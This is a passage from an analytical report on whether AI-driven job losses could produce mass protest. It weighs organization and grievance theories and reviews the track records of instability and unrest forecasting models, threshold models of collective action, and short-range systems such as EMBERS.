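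The protests are more useful as evidence about organization. Students see each other every day and can block a school without a budget or a membership list. That contact stopped during the autumn holidays. Only limited blockades returned when classes resumed on 2 November, according to Euronews' *France : premiers lycées bloqués à la rentrée des vacances d'automne* (2026). Arrests and fatigue may also have contributed to the decline, and the first day back was too early to tell whether the movement was over.

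### Forces against a movement

Concessions can satisfy part of a movement and leave the rest without support. In late October, President Trump suggested that data center developers pay communities a "dividend". Such a payment could satisfy residents angry about their bills, but it would give nothing to a clerk in another state. If it satisfied the residents, workers would lose potential allies before the two groups had formed a coalition. Concessions over jobs would be more expensive, since displaced workers need an income or another career.

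Voting may replace protest where it offers a quick result. Ohio towns could ban data centers in a single evening, so their residents had little reason to demonstrate for months. Bouchardon thought that France's approaching presidential election had seemed to channel anger over the economy, and that the unrest came from high school students, most of whom are too young to vote. This is consistent with voting replacing protest, but one case cannot establish it. Researchers could test it by comparing how often people protested in towns with a ballot measure and in similar towns without one.

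The American presidential election in November 2028 falls within the period of the example question. It could increase attention to AI and jobs, but many people who know how to organize marches will be working for candidates. A campaign rally would not qualify, because its main purpose is to win the election.

Many people also earn money from AI. Construction unions have supported data centers because their members build them, which puts the unions in conflict with residents who oppose the projects and could divide the labor movement. SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes memory chips for AI, agreed in September 2025 to pay its staff 10% of operating profit in bonuses after its union threatened to strike. Workers in that position have little reason to protest against AI because they can bargain for a share of its profits.

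The AI industry has also organized to defend itself, a response Jedlička lists among the social processes that many AI forecasts omit. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. Ruddock found that the spending achieved little. This is weak evidence of how the fund would fare against a movement over jobs, because its opponents in 2026 could point to specific buildings and electricity bills.

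Competition from other causes is probably a larger obstacle. Ruddock's list of voters' urgent concerns in November includes the cost of groceries and gas, corruption in the Trump administration and violence by immigration agents. A crowd of 100,000 would be only 1.4% of the turnout on the second No Kings day, but people who already spend their free time protesting against the president may have no time for another movement.

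Opponents could reduce the grievance if they succeed in slowing AI. Cameron describes a scenario by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which regulation and public skepticism slow the spread of AI and keep its effects on jobs manageable. Construction was continuing in late 2026, so this was more a possibility for later years than a reason to expect fewer layoffs in 2027.

### What each theory would conclude

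| Indicator | Opposition to data centers | Opposition over work |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat turnout | Frequent local protests, but little data on who returns | No series of mass marches |
| Dues-paying members | No national count | Millions in unions, few in some of the most exposed occupations |
| Paid staff | Some, through statewide and environmental groups | Many, mostly for bargaining and lobbying |
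| Strike votes | Not applicable | Strong in entertainment |
| Coalitions | Climate groups and voters of both parties | Weak, with construction unions in favor of data centers |
| Allies in office | Governors-elect in at least three states | Legislators who propose limits, with a veto in California |
| Elections in prospect | More local votes likely, then 2028 | Contract votes, then 2028 |

According to grievance theory, people fight data centers because they can see the harm on their electricity bill or from their window. Job losses from AI have been gradual and hard to trace, so few people have marched over them. If layoffs became large and sudden, a grievance theorist would expect a movement over jobs to form quickly, whether unions were strong or weak.

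An organization theorist would point out that a data center needs a permit, so residents know the date of the council meeting, can fill the room with a few dozen people and have a realistic chance of winning. An employer needs no permit to replace a clerk with software. On this view, larger job losses alone would do little to produce mass mobilization, and a forecaster should wait for unions or the groups opposing data centers to take up the issue.

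The timing of the opposition favors organization theories, though not decisively. The number of groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, and people's bills or water shortages are unlikely to have worsened that fast. Data Center Watch describes communities that had learned a common set of tactics, which suggests that the tactics spread from place to place. But a surge in new proposals could also explain much of the growth. Some towns acted before any developer arrived, which is hard to explain by hardship they had already suffered, but relative deprivation also covers losses that people expect.

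Americans have more capacity to organize against AI than they had in 2025, but the organizations with the most people have not used it for mass demonstrations over jobs. This capacity makes a later rise in layoffs more likely to lead to sustained mass mobilization, though it does not by itself justify moving the example question's starting probability far from 1.5%. A forecaster should raise the probability if a large union and the data-center groups call on their members to demonstrate together over jobs, and raise it further if most of the participants demonstrate again.

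## Check the record of forecasts made a year or more ahead

No long-range forecast of mass protest over AI has yet proved right or wrong. But researchers have spent decades trying to predict civil wars, uprisings and riots from data about countries. Their best models flag most of the places where such conflict follows, though they also raise many false alarms.

### What "over 80% accuracy" meant

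The best-known model came from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reported that the model could distinguish countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80% accuracy. Ted Gurr, who had made relative deprivation famous, was a coauthor.

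Their model was structural, meaning it forecast from slowly changing facts about a country. It used only four: the type of political regime, infant mortality compared with the world average, whether at least four neighboring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the government discriminated against a minority. Adding measures of inequality, recession and inflation did not improve it. Infant mortality partly reflects poverty, so the model did account for some hardship, but regime type mattered most.

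The events were civil wars, genocides, and collapses of democracy or of state authority. Goldstone and colleagues found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, and had usable data for 117. Because the events were so rare, they used a method that doctors use to study uncommon diseases, matching each country that became unstable with three from the same region that stayed stable. For an African country where instability began in 1969, for example, they picked three African countries that were stable from 1965 to 1971 and compared all four using data from 1967.

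The model gave each case a risk score, and the researchers chose the cutoff at which it classified unstable and stable cases about equally well. In a typical run it correctly classified 94 of the 117 unstable cases (80%) and 287 of the 351 stable ones (82%), which is where the "over 80%" comes from.

A quarter of the cases in this sample were unstable, compared with fewer than 2% in the real world. In the sample, 59% of the model's warnings were correct. Goldstone and colleagues then tested the model on almost every country from 1995 to 2004, counting the riskiest fifth each year as warnings. Instability followed 18 of those warnings and did not follow the other 233, so only 7% were correct. The model distinguished unstable cases from stable ones as well as before, catching 86% of the onsets and wrongly flagging 19% of the stable cases. The share of correct warnings fell because stable cases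 made up a much larger share of this test than of the original sample.

The warnings were still informative. A country in the riskiest fifth had about a 7% chance of instability, compared with 1.7% for the average country and 0.3% for countries outside that fifth. A government could use that difference to decide where to send a few extra diplomats, but predicting instability in every flagged country would be wrong about 13 times out of 14.

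The test was also easier than it looks. The researchers recalculated each variable's weight using only earlier data, as a real forecaster would have to, but they had chosen the four variables by looking at the whole period, including 17 of the 21 onsets in the test decade. They discovered the other four onsets later. The model had placed three of those in its riskiest fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are very few.

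### How a good model goes stale

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later found that the model's predictive power had varied a great deal over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the same decade that Goldstone and colleagues used for their test, and was relatively poor in more recent years.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab Spring alone could not explain the decline, although those uprisings began in autocracies and the model rates full autocracies as the safest type of regime. Models of armed conflict and Chenoweth and Ulfelder's models of nonviolent uprisings had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

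If Bowlsby and colleagues are right, a model's published accuracy applies to the years its makers tested it on and may overstate how well it will predict later ones. A forecaster should ask for its results in the most recent years and be wary if its only test covers a period the makers had already studied. Bowlsby and colleagues also warn against treating a successful prediction as proof of the theory behind it. Goldstone and colleagues argued that institutions matter more than economic conditions, but even if that was true in the late twentieth century, it may not be true in the 2020s.

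### The IMF's forecasts of unrest

*Forecasting Social Unrest* (2021) covers events closer to marches over lost jobs than civil wars and coups are. In it, the IMF economists Chris Redl and Sandile Hlatshwayo estimated the risk of unrest in the following year for 125 countries. They identified unrest from news coverage of protests and riots, and used more than 340 economic, social and political indicators.

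Their method, a random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. A tree sorts past cases by a series of questions, such as whether food prices rose by more than a certain amount and then whether the country had unrest the year before. This can capture patterns that a simple formula would miss, for example if high food prices matter only in countries with recent unrest.

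Unrest occurred in 16.1% of country-years. The model had a recall of 70.9% and a precision of 30.8%. For 1,000 country-years, these rates give roughly the following result.

| | Unrest followed | No unrest followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 114 | 257 | 371 |
| No warning | 47 | 582 | 629 |
| Total | 161 | 839 | 1,000 |

Unrest occurred in 16% of all cases, in 31% of those where the model gave a warning, and in about 7% of those where it did not. More than two in three warnings were false alarms. A forecaster who never warned of unrest would have been right more often, in 839 cases compared with the model's 696, but would have missed every event.

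Redl and Hlatshwayo also report a balanced accuracy of 65.9%, which is the average of the model's success rates for years with unrest and for quiet years. Guessing would score 50%. The table, however, implies about 70%. To get 65.9% with the same recall, the model would need about 328 false alarms instead of 257, which would lower its precision to 26%. The mismatch is most likely because the published figures are averages over separate test periods, and such averages need not be consistent with each other. For example, if a model is right in eight of ten warnings one year and nine of 90 the next, its average precision is 45%, although only 17% of all its warnings were correct. A forecaster using these numbers should treat the precision as somewhere between a quarter and a third.

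Past unrest was the strongest predictor, and food prices and mobile phones also helped. A model that relies heavily on past unrest will do best in countries where protest is common and worst where it breaks out after a long calm. The IMF model did worst in the years around the Arab Spring. Relying on past unrest can also lead a model to predict too much of it. Protest was unusually widespread in late 2019, especially in Latin America. It fell sharply early in the pandemic because people stayed at home, a drop that could not have been predicted from 2019 data.

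### The Arab Spring as a test

Some scholars, including the economist Timur Kuran, argue that nobody can predict uprisings because people hide what they really think. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022) tried to predict them using more computing power. They trained eight forecasting methods and five combinations of them on data from 1995 to 2008, then compared how they performed on the following years. They counted campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants, lasted a week or more, and sought to change the regime or secede.

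Their best models reached an AUC of 97.8% for armed conflicts and 82.9% for unarmed ones, compared with about 75% for unarmed conflicts using Chenoweth and Ulfelder's approach. Unarmed conflicts were under way in 6% of country-years, and armed conflicts in about 15%. In a group of 100 countries with those rates, the models would rate, on average, 16 of the 94 countries without an unarmed conflict as higher risk than each of the six that had one. For armed conflicts, they would rate only about two of the 85 peaceful countries as higher risk than the average country at war.

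Much of the models' success with armed conflict comes from predicting that wars will continue. They forecast whether a conflict, new or ongoing, would be under way the next year, and civil wars often last for years. The versions with the scores above did not use the previous year's conflicts directly, but they did use counts of recent clashes and protests, which Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari acknowledge may sometimes just reflect a conflict that has already begun. Even 82.9% is probably too high an estimate of how well the models predict whether a movement will start.

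They also published what one of their best models would have forecast for the Middle East and North Africa in 2011. The table lists six countries that had unarmed uprisings that year. The last column gives the logarithmic penalty for each forecast, the score that Chenoweth and Ulfelder used, where lower is better.

| Country | Forecast chance of an unarmed uprising | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 97.5% | 0.03 |
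| Egypt | 50.7% | 0.7 |
| Tunisia | 0.3% | 5.8 |
| Bahrain | 0.2% | 6.2 |
| Jordan | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| Syria | 0% | Infinite, if the figure was exactly zero |

The model's forecast for Egypt was an impressive success, but the model gave almost no chance to Tunisia, where the Arab Spring began. A forecaster who knew nothing about the region and gave every country the overall rate of 6% would have had a total penalty of about 15, compared with about 20 for the model. These totals cover 15 countries and leave out Syria, as well as Iran, for which the paper gives two different figures. This was an exceptional year in one region, so it is not a fair measure of the model as a whole, but it does show how much false certainty can add to the penalty. If the model had never gone below 2%, its total would have been about 13, lower than the forecaster's.

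Population and the country's religious and ethnic mix were among the variables that contributed most to the forecasts of unarmed campaigns. These barely change from year to year. They can help identify which countries are prone to uprisings, but no one could have used them to predict trouble in 2011 and not in 2009.

### The food riots of 2022

The next widely predicted wave of unrest was over food prices. Russia and Ukraine had supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, and after Russia invaded in February 2022 the United Nations food price index reached a record. High bread prices had preceded the Arab Spring, so officials and commentators warned of riots in poor countries that imported grain. In June, *The Economist* published a statistical model relating unrest to food and fuel prices, and said that many countries could expect incidents of unrest to double over the next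 year.

Protesters in Sri Lanka, which had run out of foreign currency to pay for fuel and food, drove out their president in July 2022. In a review for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, Naomi Hossain and Jeffrey Hallock counted more than 12,500 protests that year over food, fuel and living costs in 148 countries. But governments did not fall one after another as they had in 2011. Egypt, one of the world's largest wheat importers, capped the price of unsubsidized bread within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and had no uprising.

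Whether the prediction came true depends on how it was worded. Many people did protest over the cost of living, as a broad version would have predicted, but food prices did not bring another Arab Spring. A single year's count isn't enough to tell whether incidents doubled. Predicting riots also depended on predicting food prices correctly, and the food index fell through the rest of 2022 until it was slightly lower than a year earlier. Forecasts of revolt over AI have the same weakness, because they depend first on how many jobs AI eliminates and then on how governments respond.

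### Turchin's forecast for the 2020s

Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, made the most famous long-range forecast of unrest in rich democracies. In February 2010 he wrote in *Nature* that the United States and western Europe were likely to face "a period of growing instability" in the coming decade.

The forecast rested on structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone had developed earlier to explain revolutions in early modern states. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain how the American version works. It multiplies three quantities to get an index of political stress:

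- **Popular distress** rises as wages fall behind GDP per person, and as the shares of people who live in cities and who are in their twenties increase.
- **Elite competition** rises as the elite grows relative to the population, as its average income falls and as government posts become scarcer.
- **State weakness** is the national debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

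Because the model multiplies these quantities, a 20% rise in each raises political stress by 73%. The size of the elite counts twice in the second quantity, since a larger elite means both more rivals for each post and less income per member. If wages and the supply of posts stay the same, a 10% larger elite raises that quantity by 21%.

The forecast's greatest strength is that it went against the trend. Riots in major Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, and extrapolating that decline would have meant predicting calm. In the news-based archive that Turchin and Korotayev used to check the forecast, demonstrations and riots in the United States increased about tenfold after 2010. They also rose steeply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain.

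That is weaker support for the theory than it seems. The 2010 forecast gave no number or probability, so almost any increase would have counted as a success. Turchin and Korotayev had complete models only for the United States and Britain, but protest grew similarly in all five countries. A shared cause such as the financial crisis could explain that without reference to elites. A stronger test would include a country for which the theory predicted calm.

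Some of the recorded rise could also come from a change in how journalists covered protest after 2010. Turchin and Korotayev checked the archive against an independent database and found similar trends, but only up to that year. A demonstration needed only 100 people to count, so the increase might have consisted largely of small events.

Turchin later accepted a challenge to be more precise, and in 2017 he predicted that the United States would have more than 100 events of political violence per five years during the 2020s. *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* reports that the latest five-year total had just passed 100. This was a better test because he could clearly have failed it, although the count comes from his own database. But most of the events were the work of lone attackers, so correctly forecasting these shootings and arson attacks is little evidence about whether crowds will gather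 week after week.

*Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviewed 127 works and found that researchers had applied structural-demographic theory more often than they had genuinely tested it. It notes that one accurate forecast cannot validate a research program. It also cites critics who question whether anyone can measure the key variables consistently and who argue that coincidence limits what regularities can explain.

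Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos also describe a retracted 2019 study of religion that used the field's shared historical database. The study had treated missing data as evidence of absence, and correcting this reversed the result. Counts of unrest carry the same risk, since a year with no recorded riots may have been peaceful or just badly documented.

Zeng, Blank and Schroeder offer a rival forecast in *Using AI to model future societal instability*. They expect aging populations to strain government budgets, because fewer workers will pay taxes while pensions and health care cost more. In China, the working-age share of the population falls about 15 percentage points from its peak by 2050, compared with four points or less in the United States and Sweden. Zeng and colleagues therefore predict a spending crisis in China and social tensions elsewhere, instead of the political breakdown that Turchin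 describes. Because their forecast covers decades, it will be hard to score for a long time. But it fits Ponticelli and Voth's evidence that budget cuts lead to unrest, and it gives a reason to expect such cuts even if AI destroys few jobs.

### Newer models

Forecasting methods have improved faster than their record of success. *AI for Social Risk Forecasting and Explanation* (Mahony, Vemuru and colleagues, World Bank, April 2026) describes machine-learning models that use satellite images, news, social media, prices and climate data. One model predicted changes in conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 63 to 76% accuracy on data not used to train it.

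How useful that is depends on how often conflict worsened in the test cases. Mahony and colleagues also present their models as proofs of concept for fragile and climate-affected places. In a rich country, where protests are common and civil war is very unlikely, the same signals could mean something quite different.

Turchin's team is preparing separate models for 12 present-day countries and plans to publish the forecasts in advance. These forecasts will be more informative than the 2010 one if they include numbers and if the team predicts that some of the countries will stay calm.

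### What applies to AI in rich democracies

Goldstone's model offers almost no help in comparing rich democracies. It classes every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a full democracy, and few of them have high infant mortality or several neighbors at war. It also predicts a different kind of event from sustained mass mobilization. Its list of crises includes the change of regime in France in 1958 but not May 1968, when students and millions of strikers brought the country to a standstill.

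How experts classify a country's political system can affect the model's forecast more than anything happening in the economy. The model gives the highest risk to partial democracies in which hostile blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. If experts moved a country from full democracy into that group, its estimated odds of instability would rise about fourteenfold, even if wages, jobs and unions had not changed. If such a model shows a high risk for the United States, a forecaster should check whether a reclassification is the reason.

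The events that Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari forecast are also a poor match. Their model's predictions were consistently worst for Spain, a rich democracy. It missed the campaign for Basque independence, which in their data turned from mostly violent to mostly nonviolent in 2010. Spaniards also filled city squares in the spring of 2011 to protest against austerity, but the definition excludes movements that want to change policies rather than the regime. It would also exclude most movements over AI and jobs.

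The IMF's finding about past unrest is more likely to apply here, because it concerns ordinary protest and agrees with other evidence. Riots spread from parish to parish in 1830, and Hong Kong students who had marched once with their classmates were more likely to march again. By that measure, the protests of 2025 and 2026 put the United States at high risk. But the 1.5% starting probability for the example question is already based on how often huge American movements have occurred since 2017, so raising it because of recent protests would count the same evidence twice.

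General country data can justify doubling a small probability but not calling the event likely, even if the evidence is independent and as good as the IMF's model. If an event had a 1.5% chance of happening in each of 1,000 cases, a model that good would catch about 11 of the 15 expected events and raise roughly 300 false alarms. The event would therefore have a 3 to 4% chance of happening in a case with a warning.

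Bowlsby and colleagues found that models become less accurate over time, which should worry anyone forecasting AI's effects. None of these models was trained on data from a country where software had replaced a large share of office workers in a few years, because no such country existed. AI could add a cause of unrest that is missing from their data, making them less accurate than their published records suggest. That is a reason to avoid extremely low probabilities, but it is not evidence that a movement is coming, since new causes of hardship have often failed to produce one.

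Turchin's theory is the only one of these that gives a central role to disappointed graduates, the people most exposed to the decline in entry-level hiring. But his formula measures competition for elite positions through incomes and government posts, so a law firm that stopped hiring beginners would affect it only indirectly. The theory also describes pressure that builds over decades, while the example question covers two years. It supports watching graduates' prospects closely, but forecasting whether they will march in 2027 or 2028 requires indicators that change much faster.

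## Why the moment is hard to predict, and what short-range warning adds

A forecaster can know that a country is at risk without knowing which week a movement will start. The year-ahead model that gave Tunisia almost no chance of an uprising in 2011 might have done better with fresher data. But even perfect data on hardship and organization might not be enough to predict the date, because whether a first protest grows can depend on a few people and on who happens to see them.

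### One person in a hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that very little may separate a crowd that riots from one that doesn't. He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The larger the riot, the less likely the police are to arrest any one rioter, so even cautious people may join once enough others have.

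Imagine 100 people in a square whose thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 other rioters. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in. Two people are now rioting, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins them, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters and sees only one, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, too small a change for any opinion poll to detect. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

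These evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but he found a similar jump with a more natural pattern, in which most people's thresholds lie near an average of 25. About six people riot when the spread around that average (the standard deviation) is just under 12.2, and nearly all 100 riot when it is slightly larger. The second crowd is no angrier on average, but a few more people in it are willing to riot early.

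Who knows whom also matters. Suppose someone will join once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people are rioting. If he weighs everyone equally, he stays out. But if he gives each of his 20 friends in the crowd twice the weight of a stranger, and 15 of them have joined, the rioters count for 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. This is one way ties between coworkers could matter in a protest over layoffs.

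Real people do not follow exact thresholds, and *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) tests what happens when people act a little erratically. In one version of its model, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees only one rioter has about a 45% chance of joining in each round. The riot is then much less likely to stop because nobody has a threshold of 1. A small amount of individual randomness made the outcome easier to predict from how much people wanted to act, especially in large groups.

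Randomness can also start a riot in a crowd where nobody was willing to go first. Macy and Evtushenko suggest this could explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. Their result is good reason to doubt that one missing person often decides whether 100,000 people march. However, both papers' results come from models, and nobody can measure a real crowd's thresholds in advance.

### Hidden opinions

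In work published in 1989 and 1991, Timur Kuran argued that people may hide their real political views because they fear the consequences of expressing them. He called this preference falsification. In Eastern Europe before 1989, many people privately despised their governments but supported them in public. To each of these people, the rest of the population seemed loyal, so the governments looked far stronger than they were.

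Once a few people protested openly, others learned that they were not alone and joined them, which encouraged still more. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, grew from a few thousand people in September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October. Kuran cited a survey from a few months after the Berlin Wall fell in which about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

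Kuran concluded that revolutions will keep surprising people, including those who take part. To predict one, a forecaster would need to know the very things people have reason to hide, and many people do not know what they would do until the moment comes. Afterwards the revolution looks inevitable, partly because it is then safe, and even useful, to claim to have opposed the old government all along.

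His argument applies less well to AI in a democracy. Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI will make it harder to find work, and they risk nothing by saying so. Preference falsification is more likely inside companies, where an employee may praise a new AI tool in front of her manager while fearing that it will replace her. If staff were far more hostile to AI in an anonymous survey than in meetings, that would suggest hidden opposition. But most people's opinions are easier to observe than whether they would march and how many others they would need to see marching first.

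### Good probabilities without dates

Forecasts could be useful even if Kuran is right that dates can't be predicted. Granovetter's model suggests why. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%. About 37% of these crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% or so will contain one such person but nobody ready to go second. About half of the crowds will produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city will produce many, so no study of the city's conditions could reveal which crowd would riot.

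A forecaster could still estimate how often riots happen. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one gathering a year has a 10% chance of a riot that year, and a city with ten has a 65% chance of at least one. Granovetter used this to explain why the sociologist Seymour Spilerman found that the size of an American city's Black population was by far the best predictor of how many racial disorders it had in the 1960s. Larger populations may have had more incidents that could turn into riots, even if people's thresholds were the same everywhere.

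Someone who gave each of 100 such cities a 65% chance of a riot could check the forecast at the end of the year by counting how many had one. The forecast could be excellent even if every riot came as a surprise. For AI, the 10% is hard to estimate. Spilerman had hundreds of disorders to study, but there has been no mass movement over AI and jobs to show how often a layoff or a small protest leads to one.

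A forecaster can still count large AI layoffs. If each has the same small chance of setting off a movement, twice as many layoffs would roughly double the total chance, even though nobody could predict which one would do it.

### Thirty pesos in Chile

The trigger for a first protest is often small compared with the grievances behind it. On 6 October 2019, the peak metro fare in Santiago, Chile, rose by 30 pesos (about four US cents) to 830. In response, school students jumped the turnstiles in large groups. That week, President Sebastián Piñera described Chile as an oasis in a troubled region.

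On 18 October protesters set fire to metro stations, the operator closed the whole network, and Piñera declared a state of emergency. He suspended the fare increase the next day, but a week after the fires more than a million people marched in Santiago. By then their complaints included pensions, health care, schooling and inequality. The protests outlasted the 38 days that Cantoni and colleagues counted as one movement. In mid-November most of the main parties agreed to hold a referendum on a new constitution.

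The fare increase was under 4%, and Santiago's fares had risen many times in the previous decade without an uprising. A warning after each increase would nearly always have been a false alarm. Brazil's huge protests of June 2013 also began with a small rise in bus fares, from 3 to 3.20 reais. These two cases do not make fares a good indicator, because people remember only the increases that led to revolts.

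The way people protested may have mattered more than the 30 pesos. Jumping a turnstile is quick and free, so it suits people with low thresholds, and hundreds of strangers see them do it. Closing the network stranded commuters on the streets, and the government's use of soldiers then gave people a new reason to protest. The French yellow vest protests shrank, at least for a while, after the government dropped its fuel tax increase, but Chile's largest march came after its government had withdrawn the fare increase.

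A trigger for protest over AI could be equally minor, such as a leaked message in which a manager jokes about replacing staff. Trying to guess it in advance is probably a waste of time. But in Chile, fare-dodging grew for more than a week between the trigger and the mass protests, so a forecaster who noticed it would have had days to react.

### Turning posts and plans into dated alerts

American university and industry researchers, funded by a US intelligence research agency, built EMBERS to provide warnings on that timescale. The system covered ten Latin American countries and began issuing forecasts automatically in November 2012. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that it produced about 40 alerts a day. Each alert gave the predicted date, city, protesting group and reason, whether the protest would be violent, and a probability.

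Many alerts came from a program that searched news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for announced plans, using phrases such as "plan to strike". In ordinary text, it then checked for a future date in the same sentence, converted words like "tomorrow" into a calendar date, and worked out the city. To reduce false alarms, it ignored tweets shared fewer than 20 times.

Four other programs worked alongside it:

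- one combined counts of protest-related words with exchange rates, event databases and the use of Tor, software that hides people's identity online;
- one started with a few words such as "protest" and learned new ones from tweets, which is how it picked up Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper;
- one followed how topics spread from user to user on Twitter;
- one assumed that the protest patterns of the past three months would continue.

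A final step merged duplicates and dropped the alerts that seemed least likely to be accurate.

Independent analysts at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, compiled a monthly list of protests from newspapers and compared it with EMBERS's alerts. This is a much better test than most forecasting models have faced, because EMBERS had to send its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. In the 2014 results, it caught 82% of the listed protests and 69% of its alerts were correct, with an average lead time of 8.9 days. There was a trade-off between catching protests and avoiding false alerts. In Brazil it caught every listed protest, but only 45% of its alerts were correct. In Colombia 94% were correct, but it missed 41% of the protests.

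*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) gives results for three points in the program. The quality score, out of 4, measures how well an alert matched the protest's date, place, type and participants.

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days | 7 days |
| Recall | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Precision | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
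| Quality score | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

These figures are impressive, but the average warning before the protests themselves was shorter than 9.8 days. *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Deng and Ning, 2021) defines lead time as how far ahead a prediction looks, whereas EMBERS measured it from the alert to the newspaper report. If people protested on Monday and a newspaper reported it on Wednesday, an alert sent on Tuesday counted as one day early.

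The rules for a correct alert were also generous. Under the basic rules, an alert could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date, and the ten countries had hundreds of protests a month. A simple model that projected the recent rate of protest forward would have matched many of them too. EMBERS's quality score was about 0.4 points better than that model's under the basic rules, and about one point better when the predicted city had to be within 300 km of the actual one. EMBERS added information, especially about place, but much of its recall came from protests being common.

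### What EMBERS missed

The 2014 paper presented the Brazilian protests of June 2013 as a success. The later review by Muthiah and colleagues acknowledges that EMBERS missed the start of the protests but captured their growth. Once the movement was under way, about 68% of the alerts came from the program that looked for announced plans. For example, EMBERS issued an alert the day before some 5,000 protesters clashed with police near a football stadium in Fortaleza on 27 June.

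Two other failures had more ordinary causes. In March 2015 around a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS detected the beginning of the protests but not their sudden rise, because the team had just switched to new software for reading dates and had adapted its Spanish rules badly to Portuguese. EMBERS also forecast a nationwide protest in Mexico for 1 December 2014 but missed the cities and the scale, probably in part because it couldn't read the date in the hashtag #1Dmx. Today's language models would have little trouble reading such dates, so a new system should miss fewer announced protests, but better reading would not help it forecast unannounced ones.

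Muthiah and colleagues classify protests by whether a forecaster can know their cause and timing. A forecaster can know both for a march that a union has scheduled. For a spontaneous protest, the anger may be obvious for years, but the timing depends on a trigger, and most possible triggers lead to nothing. They also argue that the largest and most significant protests are usually planned, because bringing thousands of people together takes organizing and publicity. If that is right, a union-led movement over AI would be easier to predict than one like Chile's.

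A system can have high overall recall and still fail to predict surges. Suppose a country has 100 protests in a month, 80 of them announced in advance. A system that predicts those 80 and none of the others has a recall of 80%, even if the 20 it missed were the start of an uprising.

The EMBERS team tested the system on unusual events, which they defined as combinations of country, group and issue with far more protests than the previous three months would suggest. EMBERS caught more of these than the simple model. But the team identified these surges by month, so a system could miss the first days of one and still score well on the protests that followed. They counted Brazil in June 2013 as a success. The results are good evidence that EMBERS could follow a growing movement, but only weak evidence that it could predict one before it began.

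When the team removed social media from its sources, recall fell by a third, but average lead time rose by 30%. Social media helped catch more protests, while news reports and blogs gave earlier notice of the ones they mentioned. Someone watching for marches over AI layoffs might therefore learn more from union newsletters and local newspapers than from a count of angry posts.

### The last ten days before a peak

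Movements usually grow before their largest day. For each durable movement in their worldwide data, Cantoni and colleagues compared the number of cities with protests each day to the number on the peak day. The third column applies their averages to an invented movement that peaks in 50 cities.

| Day | Cities protesting, as a share of the peak | If the peak is 50 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before | 15–20% | 8 to 10 |
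| Five days before | Almost 30% | About 15 |
| The day before | 44% | 22 |
| The peak | 100% | 50 |
| The day after | 51% | About 25 |

Protest spreads steadily for more than a week and then more than doubles overnight. The pattern was similar in democracies and autocracies. A forecaster who sees protests reach 8 cities, then 15, then 22 has reason to expect them to spread further.

The table is of limited use in real time because nobody knows which day is the peak until it has passed. Protests in 22 cities could spread to 50 the next day, or they could be the peak of a smaller movement. Cantoni and colleagues also included only runs of protest that lasted at least ten days, so the table omits the many that spread to a few cities and soon died out. Someone would need to count those as well to estimate how likely a growing protest is to keep growing.

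The averages also combine very different movements. Turkish protests against the attempted coup of July 2016 had almost no build-up because the coup came without warning. In Egypt in 2011, protest jumped on 25 January, a week before the day it reached the most cities. The share was fairly stable until ten days before the peak, so some of the early 15 to 20% may be the ordinary protests that large countries have every day.

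### Protests on Twitter

Social media might show the same build-up sooner. *Protest events have a 'Twitter signature'* (Papageorgiou, Baggott and Bekker, 2024) matched tweets to 99 South African student protests against university fees in 2016. The number of tweets typically rose over the five days before a protest, peaked on the day or just after, and then slowly fell. A model trained on this pattern and on the tweets' content distinguished protests from other events with about 88% accuracy.

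The model was recognizing past protests from tweets in ten-day periods that included the protest and the days after it, so the result doesn't show that it could have predicted 88% of them. Papageorgiou and colleagues also left out protests with fewer than 20 tweets and tweets that weren't in English. Only about 15% of South Africans used Twitter in 2019.

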